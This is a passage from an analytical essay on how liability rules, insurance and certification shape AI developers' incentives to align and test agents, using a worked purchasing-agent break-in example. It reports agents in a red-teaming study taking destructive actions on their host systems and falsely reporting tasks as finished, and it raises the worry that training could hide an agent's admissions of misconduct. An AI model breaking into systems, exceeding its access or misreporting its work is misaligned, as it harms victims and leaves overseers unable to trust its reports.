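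The comparison is imperfect because Wagner was writing about diseases that appear decades after exposure, and accepts that the argument may not hold for harm that shows up immediately. A supplier can often prove a break-in from its own computer records but can't easily prove what the developer knew, so leaving an AI model untested protects its developer mainly under rules that depend on knowledge.

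One remedy is to hold the developer liable for what it ought to have known. American product liability law already does something like this by treating sellers as if they knew what reasonable testing would have revealed. The developer could then no longer protect itself by not testing. It would face the same costs as under strict liability, so the test would again be worth $25,000. But a court would have to decide how much testing was reasonable, and a developer could run the usual tests and avoid inventing a better one.

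Test results also become evidence. *Operational Agency* notes that courts admit a company's internal safety reports to prove what it knew, and argues that having such reports creates a duty to act on them. This is fair to victims, but it gives a developer that expects to ignore a warning a reason not to commission the report.

In theory, strict liability avoids this. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises earlier work showing that strictly liable parties gather the right amount of information, while under negligence the result depends on the details of the rule. It also shows that insurance can undo the incentive to gather information. In the example, a developer that stayed ignorant could insure against the average risk and fix its costs at $130,000. If it tested, its costs would be either nothing or $210,000. A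 cautious company might prefer the fixed cost, even though testing is cheaper on average.

### Who hears about bad results?

A developer that has tested its model must decide whether to publish what it found. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers grow suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. If the law requires companies to publish all results, they test less, because a bad result would reduce their sales. Either policy can be better for society under a negligence rule or no liability.

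Under strict liability, Polinsky and Shavell find that the two policies have the same effect. Customers expect full compensation, so bad results don't deter them from buying, and the company includes the expected damages in its price.

In their model, however, the people at risk are the customers. The supplier never bought the purchasing agent, and it could use a published warning to secure its own systems. Other developers could check their models for the same fault. Compulsory disclosure is therefore worth having for AI agents even under strict liability, where it should discourage testing less.

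Ramakrishnan is more pessimistic, and expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks however courts or legislatures change the rules. Society relies on developers to discover these risks, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that they look. The calculation in which a strictly liable developer gains $25,000 by testing seems to contradict this view, but only because it assumes that victims win every claim they deserve to win. If a test report might win a case that the victim would otherwise lose, even a strictly liable developer may prefer not to test. A legal duty to run certain tests would remove that choice.

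### Liability on the deployer alone

Suppose the law made only the manufacturing firm pay. The firm would expect to lose $200,000 with the 10% model and $80,000 with the 4% model, so it would pay up to $120,000 more for the safer one. The developer can produce it for an extra $50,000, so both would gain from a sale at a price between those amounts. The firm would pay only $40,000 more to reduce the risk to 2%, which wouldn't cover the developer's extra $100,000. An informed deployer would therefore buy the right amount of alignment even if the developer owed the victim nothing.

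A deployer that can't tell the two models apart will pay the same for both, so the developer has no reason to spend the $50,000. An insurer that pays victims first, as Britain has arranged for self-driving cars, could help, but only if it knew enough about the models to charge different premiums.

Bargaining can also weaken the incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The provider invests in safety before negotiating its fees, and may invest too little because the fees don't fully reward it for the benefit. In the purchasing example, the developer would still invest if it could capture half of the $120,000 benefit ($60,000), but not if it could capture only a third ($40,000).

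Moving liability to the provider might not solve this. Tsoy finds a similar outcome, presumably because the companies then bargain over a fee that reflects the provider's expected damages. The provider would again share the benefit of its safety work with its customers. This matters less if the provider sets a standard price that small customers have to accept, since it then keeps what it saves in damages. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

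Another reason not to put all the liability on one company is that the provider and the owner can both reduce the risk. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider shapes an agent through training and built-in constraints, while the owner shapes it through instructions, permissions and settings. In its experiment, twenty researchers tried over two weeks to break a group of AI agents that had unrestricted access to a command line, and some of the agents took destructive actions on the systems they ran on. Better training or tighter permissions might have prevented some of this.

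*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from Shavell's work that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing harm. In its example, the human supervisor who approves the last step faces liability, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error does not. This adds to the case for making the developer liable and letting it claim contribution from a careless firm.

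### Does better alignment count as a safer design?

Under American product liability, how much a developer spends on alignment depends largely on what the supplier can prove about the alternatives. If a court accepts that the 4% model was a feasible safer design, the 10% model is defective, because $50,000 of work would have prevented $120,000 of harm. The developer will therefore spend the $50,000 and owe nothing for the break-ins that still happen. The 2% model doesn't make the 4% model defective, because the extra work costs more than the harm it would prevent.

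If the supplier can't prove that more training would have worked, the developer only needs to make the design changes that an expert can demonstrate, so it again spends just $20,000 on visible precautions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that truly strict liability, like that for manufacturing defects, remains a viable path for AI. In this example, strict liability would lead the developer to spend another $30,000 per deployment on training.

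### How many agents to deploy

A developer also decides how many agents to use and for which tasks, which economists call the activity level. A careful driver can still cause more accidents by driving twice as far. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules affect the activity level, leaving aside legal costs and fairness.

A strictly liable developer pays $50,000 for alignment and expects to pay $80,000 in damages, so it will go ahead only with a deployment that earns more than $130,000 after other costs. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only the $50,000. It will therefore go ahead with a deployment that earns $90,000 and make a $40,000 profit. Suppliers bear $80,000 of expected harm, so society loses $40,000 even though everyone took reasonable care.

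A court could ask whether the developer should have deployed the agent at all. Courts rarely do this, because they would have to know what each deployment was worth.

The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose that even in a well-sealed environment, each run of a hacking test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $2 million intrusion, or $20 of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would skip any run from which it expected to gain less than $20. Under negligence, a developer with a good enough environment could run the test as often as it liked.

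American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. AI agents would probably not count as uncommon, since businesses use them for so much ordinary work. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the first condition but rejects the second. The number of deployments matters most when an activity is common. Too many low-value deployments would do little damage if only a few laboratories ran AI agents, but could do a great deal if thousands of businesses did.

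### The case against strict liability

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. Suppose a deployment earns the developer $100,000 and gives others $60,000 of benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as techniques that competitors copy. The combined $160,000 exceeds the $130,000 cost, so the deployment is worthwhile. A strictly liable developer would cancel it, while a developer under negligence would go ahead.

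Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly instead of letting developers impose risks on others. A subsidy of a little over $30,000 would be enough for this deployment to go ahead. Negligence also works as a subsidy, but it is poorly targeted because the amount depends on the harm that remains after reasonable care. A careful developer saves $80,000 on a deployment with a 4% chance of a break-in and only $20,000 on one with a 1% chance, even if the second does far more good. The weakness in Weil's reply is that somebody has to identify the useful deployments and pay for them. Until a legislature does so, strict liability will stop some worthwhile deployments.

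Another objection is that a supplier that expects full compensation has no reason to protect itself. Suppose a $5,000 security update would halve the 4% chance of a break-in, preventing $40,000 of expected harm. Under pure strict liability, the supplier wouldn't install it. Shavell's answer is to let the developer defend itself by showing that the supplier was careless. The supplier will then install the update to protect its claim. Comparative fault could have a similar effect.

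Even with that defence, a supplier that takes reasonable care might put too many vulnerable systems online, since the developer pays if an agent breaks into them. Shavell shows that no rule based only on how careful the parties were can lead both sides to take the right amount of care and engage in the right amount of activity. Strict liability is better if limiting the injurer's activity matters more, and negligence is better if limiting the victim's does. For break-ins, limiting the developer's activity seems more important, because ordinary businesses have to be online to sell anything.

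Strict liability could also slow the adoption of agents that are safer than what they replace. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that a legal bias against novel risks can discourage products that are safer overall. Suppose a human who buys parts for a firm causes $100,000 of expected harm to outsiders, but the law makes the firm pay for only half of it. An agent doing the same job causes $80,000 of expected harm, and somebody has to pay for all of it. Using the human looks $30,000 cheaper, although the agent does less damage. This is a good objection to treating machines more harshly than people who do the same work. The objection would disappear if the firm had to pay in full for both, but no legislature is likely to rewrite the law on human employees to make AI liability work better.

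Weil accepts that developers may move more slowly, and thinks this is often desirable. If they can make their agents much safer without losing much of the benefit, strict liability mostly pushes them to do that, but whether they can is an empirical question. Strict liability looks good in the invented figures because $50,000 of alignment work removes more than half of the risk. If alignment work achieved nothing, strict liability would affect only the number of deployments and who paid for the harm.

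Weil also argues that strict liability is easier to apply, because courts don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Yao concedes that strict liability serves victims better when there is no evidence of how the human and the agent interacted. Shavell is less sure that it saves money overall, because each case is simpler but victims bring more of them. He cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, paying $80,000 in expected damages would add at least $80,000 in legal and administrative costs. A $2 million dispute should cost proportionately less than a small claim, but the expense is still a reason to favor simple rules and quick settlements.

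### Safer, or only harder to trace?

All these incentives work only if preventing break-ins is the developer's cheapest way to reduce what it pays. It could instead spend money on making it harder for victims to prove who was behind a break-in. Its accounts might list that spending as safety work too, but it leaves the supplier no better off and hides faults that engineers need to find.

Some work is hard to classify. Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported finishing a task when the system's state showed they hadn't. A developer that trains an agent to give neater reports hasn't necessarily made it more honest. Similarly, training could stop an agent from writing that its own conduct is "unethical" without changing the conduct, which would deprive the developer of a useful warning and the victim of evidence.

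One way to tell whether alignment work made an agent safer, or only made it admit to fewer break-ins, is to check records that it can't edit, before and after the work. If those records show fewer break-ins, the agent is safer. A court or legislature that wants developers to spend on alignment should therefore protect those records.

### The rules compared

The amounts below are per deployment and assume full payment and certain detection.

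| Rule | Who pays for a break-in | Alignment spending | Testing | Disclosure of bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability on the developer | Developer | $50,000 | Worth doing if it saves more than it costs | Costs few sales if customers expect compensation |
| Negligence, if courts can judge alignment work | Developer if careless, otherwise the supplier bears the loss | $50,000 | Depends on the details of the rule | Developer prefers silence, and a duty to disclose may reduce testing |
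| Negligence, if courts see only visible precautions | Developer if those were missing, otherwise the supplier bears the loss | $20,000 | Little reason to go beyond what courts expect | As above |
| Known-trait rule | Developer if it knew of the tendency | $0 if it avoids finding out | Strongly discouraged | Discouraged, because it proves knowledge |
| Known-trait rule that includes what the developer ought to have known | Developer if reasonable testing would have revealed the tendency | $50,000 | Encouraged, up to what courts consider reasonable | Still risky for anything beyond the usual tests |
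| Employer's rule | Whichever company counts as the employer, if the agent fell below a human standard | $50,000 if that is the developer, otherwise as in the next row | Depends on who the employer is | Depends on who the employer is |
| Liability on the deployer alone | Deployer | Up to $50,000, if the deployer is informed and the price rewards the work | Worth doing if customers pay for proof of safety | Developer publishes good results and hides bad ones |
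| Product liability for design | Developer if a safer design was feasible, otherwise the supplier bears the loss | $50,000 if better alignment counts as a safer design, otherwise about $20,000 | Useful, but may reveal a safer design the developer didn't use | Discouraged, because it helps to prove a defect |

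## When the liable party cannot pay or cannot be found

A strictly liable developer spends $50,000 to align its purchasing agent because it expects to pay for every break-in. But a court can take only what the developer owns, and only if somebody traces the break-in to the developer. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company treats any award larger than its assets as if it equaled them.

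Suppose the developer has only $500,000, so that a $2 million award costs it $500,000.

| Alignment spending | Chance of a break-in | Expected payment | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $50,000 | 4% | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| $150,000 | 2% | $10,000 | $160,000 |

The developer now does best financially by spending nothing on alignment work. The first $50,000 of that work would pay for itself only if the developer had at least about $833,000 in assets.

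A rich developer behaves the same way if victims can trace only one in four break-ins. It expects to pay for a quarter of the harm, so its expected payments are again $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000, and it spends nothing.

Multiplying damages by four solves the tracing problem if the developer can pay the larger award. It pays $8 million in the one case in four that is traced to it, so its expected payments return to $200,000, $80,000 and $40,000, and it spends the $50,000 on alignment work. Multiplication doesn't change the incentives of the developer with $500,000, which loses everything whether the court awards $2 million or $8 million. It can also fail for a developer that could easily pay an ordinary award. If a developer has $3 million in assets and one break-in in four is traced, doing nothing has an expected cost of $75,000, while doing the alignment work has an expected cost of $80,000,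 including the work itself, so the developer saves money by doing nothing.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that the two problems have identical effects only in simple cases like the table. The effects differ when a precaution limits the damage instead of preventing it. Suppose a developer that has done no alignment work could spend $20,000 on a shutdown system that halves the loss from a break-in. If victims trace one break-in in four, the system saves $25,000, so the developer buys it. The developer with $500,000 would lose everything with or without the system, so it has no reason to buy one.

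Shavell thought that negligence suffers less from this problem than strict liability, because a careful developer pays no damages. If the developer had $500,000, its expected damages for carelessness would equal the $50,000 cost of care, so a slightly richer developer would take care. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that this advantage can disappear if courts make careless defendants pay only for accidents that care would have prevented. The developer's expected damages would then fall to $30,000, and the assets needed to make care worthwhile would go back up to $833,000.

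### Who is in this position?

An AI system sued in its own name can lose only the money it holds. If a purchasing agent's fund holds $50,000, a 10% chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $5,000, which would not justify spending $50,000 on alignment.

A deployer can put itself in the same position by running its agents through a company with few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable merely because the companies were thinly funded. Such a deployer also has less reason to pay for safety. With only $500,000 at stake, it would pay up to $30,000 extra for the model with the 4% risk, less than the additional $50,000 the developer must spend to produce it.

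Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, combine both problems. Suppose a person with $20,000 runs one at home, there is a 10% chance that it causes a break-in, and victims trace one such break-in in ten. That person's expected payment is $200. For anyone with money to answer for the harm, the law has to reach the developer, which shaped the model but can't monitor or recall the copies. This lack of control is a real drawback of publishing the weights, though it also makes strict liability harsher on open developers than on those that can cut off a customer.

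A large enough catastrophe would leave any company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, so the harm would be about $13 trillion. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying a fraction of that has no financial reason to care whether one million or two million people die.

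### Does liability change what companies do?

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) tested something close to the judgment-proof model on American factories. Federal law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before 1998, some appeals courts made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this kind of liability to parents that had run the polluting facility themselves. Using a sample of 6,953 parent companies, the study compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions where courts already applied the narrower rule.

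Over the next five years, the affected plants increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5–9% relative to the others. They made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not detectably change, so the plants were polluting more to produce about the same amount. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts.

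This evidence applies well to deployers that put risky agents into subsidiaries, but less well to a large developer facing a $2 million claim it can pay from its own assets. Factory operators also know fairly well how to pollute less, while developers are still learning how to align agents, so the same incentive might do less to make agents safe.

The best evidence that liability can do harm comes from medical implants. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer. Suppliers then began withdrawing from the whole implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices.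 In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could follow this pattern, since large suppliers serve many start-ups that would go bankrupt if sued. A model developer might refuse to serve hospitals if it had to pay the damages owed by every medical start-up that failed. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business and DuPont did not design them, whereas agents are central to an AI developer's business and the developer trains the behaviour that does the damage. Galasso and Luo also cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which greater liability was associated on average with more research spending or patenting. Their later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that device companies introduced fewer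 new products in categories that attracted lawsuits but did not slow their patenting.

Reducing liability sometimes has little effect on what people do. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina changed their laws in 2003 and 2005 so that patients suing over emergency care had to prove gross negligence rather than ordinary carelessness. *The Impact of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (2014) used a 5% sample of Medicare patients to compare these states with their neighbours from 1997 to 2011. Scans, charges and admissions should have fallen if fear of lawsuits had been driving doctors to order unnecessary care. Eight of the nine comparisons showed no reduction, and the ninth showed a 3.6% fall in charges in Georgia.

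Some tort reforms do change how doctors practice. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced the amount of care without making patients worse off. If so, liability had led doctors to provide some treatment that protected them more than their patients. AI developers could similarly pay for tests and paperwork that look good in court. Malpractice insurance also covers most of the cost of a claim against a doctor, so this evidence applies better to well-insured developers than to those that pay claims themselves.

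None of these studies is about AI, and the events of 2026 don't yet show how liability affects AI developers. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face intrusion, but it was facing worldwide publicity and an Attorney General's investigation as well as possible damages. To isolate the effect of liability, a researcher would need to compare developers that faced similar publicity under different liability rules.

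### Compulsory insurance, and what insurers will sell

The developer with $500,000 won't insure itself voluntarily, because full cover would cost it at least $130,000 ($80,000 for the premium and $50,000 for alignment work), while going without cover costs it only $50,000. A law could require it to buy cover. If the insurer can check whether the developer has done the alignment work, it will charge $80,000 with the work and $200,000 without, so the developer will do the work. If the insurer can't check, it will charge the same either way. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance then makes things worse, because the developer no longer has even its own $500,000 at risk.

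A minimum asset requirement avoids that problem but is crude. A rule that only companies with at least $2 million in assets may run purchasing agents would exclude a small developer that could comfortably pay for the $80,000 of expected harm.

Much therefore depends on whether insurers can judge alignment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that most of the risk from agents currently falls under insurance policies that don't mention it and whose premiums don't account for it. Past claims are a poor guide to future losses because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. The paper recommends that insurers base premiums partly on tests of the agent, much as cyber insurers can hire people to attack a client's network. Such tests seem feasible for an agent's permissions and monitoring. Insurers would find its training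 about as hard to judge as courts would, although insurers can demand access before anything goes wrong.

Cyber insurers have mostly responded to the 2026 incidents by clarifying their policies. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), QBE treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risks and still covers losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. The supplier's own cyber policy might therefore pay for the purchasing agent's break-in. Cover is less certain when an agent does damage using access its owner deliberately gave it, because there may be no intruder. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for failures that hit many businesses at once.

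Other kinds of insurance are becoming harder to rely on. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders haven't checked for them. The manufacturing firm could discover after the break-in that no insurer will pay the supplier on its behalf. Specialist cover is starting to appear. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million and plans to monitor a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Compulsory cover would need insurers like this, but $10 million would pay for only five break-ins like the supplier's.

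The main obstacle to larger insurance policies is that copies of one model can fail at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. If a legislature made insurance compulsory now, there might be no insurer willing to sell it.

### Weil's punitive damages

For harms too large to insure, Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts add punitive damages when a smaller incident comes from the same danger as a possible catastrophe. The developer would have to pay in advance because no court could make it pay for the catastrophe afterwards.

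Suppose a way of testing agents carries a one in a million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $10 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing a small intrusion that exposes the same weakness. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for the intrusion, the developer would expect to pay $10 million for the catastrophic risk, which equals the expected harm.

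The idea is clever, but a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million figure. If the true figure were one in ten million, the award would be ten times too high. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and the $1 billion would be 500 times the supplier's loss. A small developer could not pay $1 billion any more than it could pay $10 trillion. This helps explain why Weil would, according to a Harvard College (2026) talk announcement, combine these damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

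Developers might also learn to prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and would base the size of the award largely on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the risk of the large one. That is the right basis, but nobody knows how to measure it well. In another article, for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability works poorly for huge risks that are unlikely to give any warning first.

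### Owners and industry funds

If the deployer is a subsidiary with $500,000 and its parent has $50 million, making the parent liable restores the full incentive to prevent harm. Shavell's condition for making another party liable is that it has money and can control what the company does. Parent companies usually meet this condition, and Akey and Appel's results suggest that they respond to liability. Someone with a few hundred dollars invested in an AI company usually can't tell it how to test its agents. Courts should therefore be more willing to impose liability on a controlling parent than on ordinary investors.

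Nuclear liability law offers a model for losses larger than one company can bear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes rules that make the reactor's operator liable without proof of fault, send all claims to that operator and require it to have financial cover. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 adds a shared fund. If an accident exhausts the operator's insurance, every other reactor operator has to contribute, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety.

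A fund for frontier developers could work the same way. Each developer would have a reason to object if a competitor tested hacking agents in a poorly contained environment, and the technical knowledge to recognise the problem. But there are dozens of American reactor sites and only a handful of frontier developers, so each developer's share would be large, and they might use their meetings to collude on other matters. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model, whereas a reactor stays at its licensed site.

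The Act also limits the industry's total liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) puts the limit at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Like the developer with $500,000, operators do not pay for harm beyond a certain amount, but in their case Congress set the limit. Above it, direct regulation has to give operators the reason to prevent harm that liability does not, as licensing and inspection do for reactors.

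*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance only for catastrophes, preferably from a mutual, an insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the risk would stay inside one company. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the proposal is sensible because customers already punish developers for everyday errors, and a mutual would have a few large clients it could afford to inspect. Public funds could compensate victims beyond what the insurance covers, though a developer that expects the government to pay has less reason to be careful.

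### Making agents easier to trace

Agent identifiers and logs help when the liable party cannot be found. If victims could trace three break-ins in four instead of one, a solvent developer would expect to pay $150,000 if it did no alignment work, and $110,000 in total if it spent $50,000 on that work. It would therefore do the work even without a damages multiplier. In this example, tracing a little over 40% of break-ins is enough to make the work the less expensive option.

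An identifier, like a car's number plate, helps a victim only if nobody has removed it. Companies that host agents could attach identifiers and keep the logs where the agents can't edit them, but somebody running an open-weight model at home could leave out both. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but that wouldn't stop an agent that breaks in. Identifiers will therefore help most with ordinary commercial agents like the purchasing agent, and least with deliberate misuse. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to demand a forensic report before settling a major claim, which would give companies a financial reason to keep good logs.

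### Less liability for certified developers

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability instead of enforcing it. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model caused harm, courts would presume that the developer was not liable, though the victim could rebut it. The bill was before the state Senate's appropriations committee in June 2025. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from the same month, would protect developers from some suits over AI that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers published details of their models.

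There are good arguments for certification. Specialists who examine a model before release can assess training that a jury would not understand, so certification could reward the $30,000 of alignment work that courts miss under a negligence rule. Developers would also know in advance what the law required. Galasso and Luo's results on implants show that fear of liability can drive suppliers out of a useful market, and that an exemption may bring them back.

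In its analysis of the bill that banned the autonomy defence, the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that any company immune from liability has less reason to take care, and that injured people then have to absorb losses they did not cause. A presumption is milder than immunity, but the supplier would need evidence to overcome it, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files. Certifiers that compete for developers' fees may also be tempted to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. A certificate also can only cover dangers that somebody thought to test for.

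Protection from liability is also worth least to the developers that most need another reason to be careful. The developer with $500,000 expects to pay at most $50,000 in damages, so it would not spend more than that to earn a certificate. A large developer would gain far more, but ordinary liability already gives it a reasonably strong reason to be careful. A legislature could instead let certification protect developers from punitive damages but not from paying compensation. Careful developers would still benefit from submitting to inspection, and the supplier could still recover its $2 million.
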